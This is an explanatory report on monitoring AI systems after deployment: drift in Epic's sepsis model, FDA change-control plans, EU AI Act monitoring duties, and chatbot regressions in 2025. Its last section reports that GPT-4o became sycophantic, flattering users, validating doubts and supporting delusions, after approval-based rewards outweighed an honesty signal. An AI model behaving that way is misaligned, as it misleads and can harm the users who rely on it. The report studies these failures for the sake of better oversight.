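A control chart is a simple way to notice such a change. It has a centre line and two limits, which the hospital calculates from a stable period and which ordinary variation should rarely cross. For weekly values, a common formula is

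$$\text{limits}=\bar{x}\pm 2.66\,\overline{MR}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average and $\overline{MR}$ is the average change from one week to the next, ignoring its direction. The factor 2.66 puts the limits about three standard deviations from the average.

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.03% of patients had an alert on a given day, and this share changed by an average of 0.32 percentage points from one week to the next. The limits are therefore about 8.2% and 9.9%. The same calculation for the number of alerts per day gives limits of 832 and 1,009.

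| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% (above limit) |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 (above limit) | 15.2% (above limit) |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 (above limit) | 20.5% (above limit) |

The share crosses its limit in the week beginning on day 7. The number of alerts stays within its limit that week because the hospitals had about 16% fewer patients, then crosses it a week later. As with crashes and miles, the rate gives an earlier warning than the count. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a chart might have helped, though these figures are pooled, not Michigan's own. A real chart should have a baseline longer than eight weeks.

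The chart shows that something changed, but not that the alerts became less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a larger share may have needed attention. The increase was still a problem for nurses, who had over 40% more alerts to answer.

### Why drift need not mean worse performance

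Hospitals can also monitor the model's inputs. A simple check compares figures such as average age, typical heart rate or the share of patients with a missing blood test between this week's patients and the training data. It doesn't require diagnoses, so hospitals can run it on the same day. It is good at catching a broken data feed, such as when a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units.

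But a large shift in the inputs can leave the model just as good as before, or make its alerts more reliable. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the share of cases the model catches (sensitivity), the share of healthy patients it leaves alone (specificity) and how common sepsis is:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

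In the 2021 study, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and prevalence 6.6%, which gives a PPV of 12%. If a wave of infections doubled the prevalence and nothing else changed, the PPV would rise to 23%. An input check would raise an alarm during that wave, even though each sepsis alert would be more likely to be correct.

The AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, but it depends on which patients the hospital treats. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, Dutta and colleagues tested how well the newer version of the model predicted sepsis within eight hours. They measured an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A change in the mix of patients can therefore shift the overall AUC, just as a change in the mix of driving shifts a crash rate.

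Performance can also get worse without visible drift. Only about 3% of these patients had sepsis, so if a new infection caused sepsis with milder symptoms, the average inputs would hardly change.

The hospital therefore needs a chart for performance too. Suppose it has 200 alerts a week and a PPV of 12%. With limits set at three standard deviations, chance alone would move the weekly figure between about 5% and 19%. If the PPV halved to 6%, the weekly figure would fall below the lower limit in only about one week in three. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects a small, lasting decline sooner because it adds up the weekly shortfalls, much like the running score for comparing two vehicle releases.

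How often a model is reviewed also matters. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, includes a sample monitoring plan with a quarterly review. The maker or hospital has to revalidate the model if the AUC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. These triggers are clear, but in 2020 the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled in about three weeks, and a quarterly review might not have caught the increase until it was over.

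### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced a regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the new one sent alerts.

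| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new one did better at every site. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it does not rule out negative flips, the cases that an old release gets right and a new one gets wrong. The researchers set both versions to catch 60% of cases, but the published totals do not show whether they caught the same patients. Up to 40% of all septic patients could have been flagged by the old version and missed by the new one.

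The thresholds also show why a hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The 60% figure also excludes the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a blood count, which the new version needs to give a reliable score in the first hour. Counting these patients as missed lowers the 60% to about 42%.

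Most alerts are still false. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Results look better when measured over a whole hospital stay, because a patient counts as caught if any earlier score crossed the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 per hospitalisation but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

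A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 and scored it against three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition between two releases could easily mistake the resulting change in AUC for a regression or an improvement in the model. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each week, with the definition and model fixed, and detected no drift.

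### When the truth arrives late or the alert changes it

In Michigan's data, the median hospital stay was 7.5 days for patients with sepsis and 0.7 days for those without it. If the hospital reviewed last week's alerts but counted only patients who had gone home, it would leave out most of the sepsis cases and conclude that nearly every alert was false. To compare weeks fairly, it should judge each one after the same delay, such as 30 days.

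Waiting for patient outcomes does not show whether an alert was correct if the alert changed the outcome. If a nurse responds to an alert and a doctor treats the infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that a model appears less accurate the more harm it prevents. A hospital could therefore retrain or switch off a model that works well.

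A hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients illustrates the size of the effect. The model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without an alert. Another 100 patients develop sepsis without being flagged. Early treatment prevents sepsis in 80 of the 200 flagged patients who would otherwise have developed it.

| | Without any response to alerts | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
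| Flagged patients with sepsis | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 20% | 12% |
| Share of cases caught | 67% | 55% |

Ansari and colleagues correct the recorded figures with an estimate of how much the alerts changed the outcome:

$$\mathrm{PPV}_{\text{corrected}}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

$P(D\mid A)$ is the recorded share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, here 0.12. $P(A)$ is the share of patients with an alert, 0.1. $CE(M)$ is the model's effect on the overall sepsis rate, which is −0.008 because the model prevented 80 cases among 10,000 patients. The result is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, the correct value.

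The hospital cannot observe the 80 prevented cases, so it has to estimate them from how well the treatment works and how many more patients have received it since the alerts began. The estimate requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. The method worked well in simulations, but it assumes one prediction per patient, and Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

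The simpler options each have a serious drawback. The hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which gives accurate figures but is hard to defend once staff rely on the alerts. It could track deaths from sepsis, but these also depend on the season, staffing and whether clinicians trust the model. Running the model without showing staff its alerts, as at Mass General Brigham, avoids the problem only until the alerts go live.

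Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient who would have recovered without them, that patient may count as a correctly predicted case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch. This suggests that alerts did not inflate the total number of cases, but they could still have changed which patients received the orders. Such a change would favour the new version, because only its alerts reached clinicians.

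### Whether the model was a regulated device

It is unclear whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ever regulated Epic's model as a medical device. Neither of the large 2026 studies mentions an FDA authorisation for it. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. But FDA guidance from 2022 treated software as a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. The FDA has also authorised another company's AI tool for predicting sepsis. In 2021, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software.

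As a result, hospitals may have had to discover the first version's weaknesses themselves. They also replaced it at their own pace. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### The FDA's plan for changes

The maker of software that is a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). This requirement suits a pacemaker better than a model that its maker retrains every few months. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker can describe future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The FDA's current guidance on PCCPs for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The first final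 version dates from December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the plan's three parts. A hypothetical sepsis tool shows what each might contain.

- The description of changes lists what the maker may alter. It may retrain the model on new data from adult patients, but not add inputs or extend the tool to children.
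- The modification protocol says how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and install each update. Here, the new model must catch at least 60% of cases on 20,000 recent hospital stays that it has never seen, and at least 55% in each type of ward.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, more training data from city hospitals might make the tool worse in rural ones.

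Suppose an update catches 66% of cases overall but only 48% in intensive care. It fails, because the plan sets a limit for each type of ward. The maker records the failure and does not release the update. It can retrain the model and test it again, preferably on new data. It cannot simply lower the limit to 45%, because a change to the plan itself generally needs a new submission. So do a new medical purpose and any other significant change that the plan does not cover. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions. (The EU's AI Act has its own rule for changes planned in advance.)

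As under UL 4600, an update can meet every limit and still perform worse than the current release. A careful manufacturer would therefore add to the protocol a comparison of the two, including a count of the patients whose sepsis only the current release detected.

### What the FDA has asked since 2025

A change plan helps to keep bad updates out of hospitals, but a device can also get worse without an update. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked about performance indicators, data sources, the balance between human review and automated monitoring, and what should trigger a closer look. The agency was most interested in methods already in use at scale. It also noted that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing hospital.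 The request set no requirements, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for feedback on topics including monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*).

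The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Its president, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI.

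Public evidence of monitoring is scarce. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some makers may monitor their devices without publishing a plan, so the share of tools that are monitored could be higher. Evidence of how the devices affect patients' health is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He linked 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

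### Company or hospital

In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to consider making vendors responsible for monitoring after deployment. This makes sense because a vendor with data from many hospitals can detect a decline sooner than a single hospital can. Suppose a small hospital has five sepsis cases a month and the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%. Over a year, the model would catch about 27 cases instead of 36, so the hospital would need most of that year to be confident of the decline. A vendor with data from 100 such hospitals would expect 225 catches instead of 300 in the first month, a difference far too large to be chance.

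But pooled data can hide a failure at one hospital, and the vendor does not automatically learn which patients fell ill. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore want each health system to validate the model locally. Schabacker likewise asks buyers how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device offline. He doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection unless the hospital audits how often reviewers catch serious errors. Michigan's pause in April 2020 shows the value of local authority, because nurses noticed the problem and their own institution could act on it.

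The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, supports the FDA's aim but wants rules that are workable for healthcare providers, and warns that badly calibrated ones could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Paragon Health Institute proposes dividing the work of periodically retesting devices, with longer intervals between tests if a device proves stable. Hospitals would not need to see the maker's code, nor makers the patient data, which removes two common objections to sharing the work. However, makers would find it harder to diagnose a failure without the records of the patients involved.

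Local training complicates any such division. At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the model's design and inputs, while the health system matched the inputs to its records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits. Each health system that trains the model this way has, in effect, its own release, which no other hospital has tested. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A model that a vendor designs and a hospital trains falls between that category and an ordinary commercial device, so its contract should state who checks each retrained version and who can switch it off.

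## The EU AI Act: monitoring plans for high-risk systems

American hospitals largely had to discover the weaknesses of their sepsis alerts themselves. The EU's AI Act gives this job to the provider of a "high-risk" system, which must keep checking the system for as long as it is in use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, as in robot-assisted surgery, or if it has a use listed in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

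### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 requires the provider to set up and document a system for post-market monitoring, the EU's term for collecting and reviewing data on a product after its sale. This monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the product's life, so it cannot just wait for complaints. The data must show whether the product still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its product interacts with other AI systems.

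The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect. Three other duties provide data for the monitoring or depend on its results.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly to support monitoring. For most systems, it does not list what to record, and it does not mention the software release. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That can be too short, because an employer may need a year to find out whether a promotion was a good decision, and by then the log of which release recommended it may be gone.

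**Monitoring by users.** Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. A deployer that has reason to believe the system presents a risk must also tell the authorities and stop using it.

**Serious incidents.** Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. A rejected job applicant cannot tell that a new release turns down women more often than the old one did. Someone has to compare many decisions to detect this, so a provider that monitors badly may miss the breach and never report it.

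### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives examples of changes that do and do not qualify. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project.

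#### A change that needs a new assessment

A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then starts using the system to evaluate current employees for promotion. The department adds attendance records and performance reviews, which were not in the model's training data, and a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The purpose has changed, and the new data and feature may change how well the system works. If these changes were not anticipated in the first assessment, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification.

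Because the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, including the monitoring plan. The original vendor must give it technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the retailer does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. It would also carry out the new assessment itself, since biometric systems are currently the only listed use that outside bodies assess. So even a substantial modification does not guarantee that anyone independent examines the new version.

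#### A change that the provider planned

A hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The provider recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had described this kind of update in advance, so CERRE considers it unlikely to be a substantial modification.

Suppose the provider's documentation allows a yearly recalibration with the same inputs, as long as the area under the curve (AUC) stays at 0.80 or higher, both overall and for patients over 75. An update that scores 0.84 overall and 0.82 for patients over 75 can go out without a new assessment. One that scores 0.84 overall and 0.77 for patients over 75 is outside the plan. This exemption from reassessment resembles the FDA's authorised change plans, although for most of the listed uses no outside body approves the limits. Under both,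 an update within the limits can still perform worse than the version it replaces.

CERRE's hospital example also shows a danger that checking the updated model alone would miss. A different vendor's alarm system monitors patients after surgery, and its sensitivity depends on the model's risk score. Suppose the old model rated 20% of patients as high-risk and the recalibrated one rates 12%. In a hospital with 1,000 operations a month, about 80 more patients each month would then have the less sensitive alarm settings, although nobody had changed the alarm system. Article 72 requires providers to analyse this kind of interaction. But neither vendor can easily observe the other's product in use, so the hospital probably has to notice the change and tell them both.

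#### Cases in between

Many ordinary changes are harder to classify. A vendor may replace the language model in its hiring tool with a newer one, which can change the tool's accuracy considerably. Or the retailer may use a setting the vendor provides to lower the score applicants need for the shortlist. That changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data, so a monitoring team that only compares release numbers would miss it.

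The provider has to decide before release whether an unplanned update is a substantial modification, which depends on whether it affects compliance. If field data later show that the update accidentally reduced accuracy below the required level, the provider has been selling a substantially modified system without the assessment it needed. UN Regulation 171 has a similar weakness in its rule on "significant" changes.

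CERRE wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to include criteria, lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical performance thresholds. It also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves room for later updates. However, a provider could describe its future changes so vaguely that almost any update counts as planned, which is a good reason to insist on numerical limits.

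### The new dates and the missing standards

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI". It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
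| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, but it did not postpone Article 72. Providers therefore have little to monitor against in practice until December 2027.

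Systems already on the market by then are also exempt from the Act unless public authorities are meant to use them or their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, leave the model unchanged for years and never need a monitoring plan under the Act. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a model that nobody updates can still get worse through drift. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off updates, including ones that would make the system safer.

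The Commission has not yet issued its template for monitoring plans. The original Act required it to adopt a binding one by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, to give providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation. If the Commission issues the guidance on the deadline, providers of hiring tools will have three months to use it before their requirements apply.

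European standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical instructions. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available and the rest were in development.

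That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how an organisation in any sector defines, implements and maintains its quality management system. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Act makes post-market monitoring part of quality management, so the standard should help a provider organise that monitoring. Because it applies to every sector, it is unlikely to set a limit on wrong rejections by a hiring tool.

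Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the remaining standards are developing. On 27 November, EU ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make their development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What a plan contains: the Spanish guideline

Until the Commission's guidance arrives, providers can use a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which the agency last revised on 10 December 2025. It is not binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. It recommends that a plan cover the following:

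- continuous automated monitoring, with alerts
- periodic tests of accuracy and performance
- a procedure and a draft form for incident reports
- communication with users and regulators
- training for the people who supervise and operate the system
- a way to adapt the plan when the system or the law changes

For each monitoring task, the provider records the purpose, the frequency, the person responsible and how that person reports the result. For each indicator, it records the data source, the normal range and, if applicable, the associated risk. An AESIA indicator therefore has limits and a stated meaning, which a bare KPI lacks. It is not an SPI as UL 4600 defines the term, because crossing a limit does not show that a particular safety claim is false.

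The guideline suggests four groups of indicators, with example ranges.

| Group | Example | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Share of predictions that are wrong | 0–10% |
| Infrastructure | Processor use | 20–90% |
| User actions | Logins per day | 100–1,000 |
| Security | Unauthorised changes to files | None; a single change is important |

#### One indicator from definition to action

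In one of AESIA's examples, the indicator for a smart insulin pump is the number of predictions it makes per minute, which is normally between 90 and 180. A rate above 180 could mean that the pump has an unreported error, and a rate below 90 could mean that it is overloaded.

One day the count jumps to 3,640, about 20 times the upper limit. The pump writes the number to a log, and the monitoring software sends it to a central database over a secure connection. The alert system compares it with the range and notifies the supervisors, for example by email or text message. They check the pump's recent records and find that the problem affects only one device, which someone needs to inspect in person. They then write an incident report covering when the anomaly began, its effects, the pump's settings and the steps taken so far.

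The sequence is clear, but the guideline leaves the most important decisions to the provider: how quickly someone must respond, whether the pump should stop giving insulin in the meantime, and who warns the patient. An email to a supervisor is too slow if the pump is about to deliver a dangerous dose, so the pump also needs an on-board safeguard.

The provider must also work out the limits. AESIA warns readers not to treat the guideline's examples as specifications, and two of them have unsuitable limits. The prediction range above is inconsistent with another passage, in which the same pump normally makes about 45 predictions a minute, which would set off an alarm. The guideline also gives 70 to 99 mg/dL as the acceptable range for blood sugar, but people with diabetes commonly aim for 70 to 180, so an alert at 99 would go off much of the time.

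The number of predictions is also a poor measure of their quality. If a new release made the pump calculate doses 20% too high, the pump could still make 128 predictions a minute. The provider would need an indicator that measures harm more directly, such as low-blood-sugar episodes per 1,000 patient-days, calculated separately for each release.

#### Measuring whether the system is right

The guideline gives more useful advice on accuracy in its other example, a system that recommends employees for promotion. The right answer may not be known for years, so AESIA suggests leaving a sample of employees to human evaluators and comparing their decisions with the system's. The provider can also retrain the model on this sample, because retraining only on people promoted on the system's recommendation would gradually reinforce the model's earlier preferences.

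The guideline also recommends keeping a history of test results. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2%, every result is still above a 98% minimum, and only the history shows the decline. But the guideline's lists of indicators do not include a comparison between releases.

The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 employees deserve a promotion. A system that recommended nobody would be right about the other 950, so its accuracy would be 95%, within the guideline's example range of 85% to 100%. Its recall, the share of deserving employees it finds, would be zero. AESIA also lists recall and notes that it matters most in lopsided cases like this one, but the provider chooses which measures to use.

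### Objections and replies

Article 72 doesn't require any particular indicators or thresholds, so a provider can choose measures that its system passes easily. A fair defence is that one article has to cover systems as different as exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single list would suit them all, but this doesn't rule out lists for particular uses. Article 15 provides a partial check. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a customer or authority can compare field results with that figure. The usefulness of this comparison depends on the measure the provider declares, as the promotion example shows.

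Companies in regulated sectors object that they already monitor their products under other laws. Article 72 lets many of them add the AI Act's elements to their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent, and banks and insurers can do the same for certain uses. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, which of the Act's duties it can limit where product law already gives the same protection. Article 72 is not among the duties eligible for this, so companies can merge their monitoring systems but cannot use this route to drop the AI Act's monitoring requirements.

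Cost is a bigger worry for small firms. The Act already requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan. This reduces the paperwork but not the amount of data needed for monitoring. Like a small hospital with few sepsis cases, a small provider may need to pool data from several customers or test its software more thoroughly before each release.

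### Vehicles, machinery and medical devices

Article 72 does not apply to cars, because the AI Act leaves the rules for vehicles, aircraft and some other products to the laws for those sectors. When the Commission writes new rules under vehicle law, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but these do not include Article 72. The duty to monitor automated driving in use comes from the UN vehicle regulations and the EU's own vehicle law.

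The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, including products like the factory vehicle that brakes for people. For machinery, the monitoring duty carries over: the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law, and these must reflect Articles 72 and 73 and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, a maker of factory vehicles cannot know exactly what it will have to monitor.

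Medical devices remain under both laws. Their manufacturers must already carry out post-market surveillance, and Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* reports that an EU expert group published common guidance on it in 2025. A manufacturer can add the AI Act's elements to its existing surveillance system. For a sepsis tool, this could mean checking whether the model misses more cases in one ethnic group than in another, even if its overall accuracy is stable. The manufacturer reports harm to patients under device law and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

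## Chatbot releases that got worse: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

People can agree that a car has failed when it drives past a stopped school bus, and count how often this happens. A chatbot, however, may answer questions about tax law, grief and computer code, and its maker has no complete list of what it must get right. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of chatbots that got worse in 2025. OpenAI had changed its model, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Anthropic's model stayed the same, but the software that runs it changed.

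### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

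OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good responses and then applying reinforcement learning. In that step, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

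A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user plans to quit a job without any savings, and the model can write a candid reply or an encouraging one. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.9 and the encouraging one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.69. It still scores higher after a change raises the thumbs share to 35%. After a second change of the same size raises the share to 40%, the encouraging reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70.

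Before the launch, OpenAI ran its fixed test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

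Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. In UL 4600's terms, OpenAI had a claim about its model but no indicator that could show the claim was false.

A larger A/B test would not have helped much, because it would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the test, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned what OpenAI had just trained it to do.

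User approval can rise because a chatbot gives better answers or because it gives more pleasant ones. People also rate a reply immediately, but may need months to find out that its advice, such as to quit a job, was a mistake. A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up, since OpenAI found that it usually means something went wrong. A developer could treat a fall in approval as a reason to investigate, without treating a rise as evidence of safety.

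#### The withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched user feedback and other early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was therefore in general use for about four days. OpenAI responded much faster than Waymo did to its school bus fault, but it had exposed all its users to a problem that some of its own testers had sensed.

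OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, invented facts or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to spot checks by experts, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an extra trial with volunteers.

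Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The launch had been expected in October, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a model before users see it, but one case doesn't prove that the new process is reliable.

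### The same model on faulty servers

Anthropic's Claude models run on three types of chip, and customers use them through Anthropic or Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three faults in this infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Effect | Known extent | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
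| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips | Poor choice of the next word | Confirmed for one model, suspected for two others | Began in late August; changes reversed 4 to 12 September |

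The routing fault was minor until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A programmer in a long session could therefore have nearly every request misrouted while the overall share stayed below 1%.

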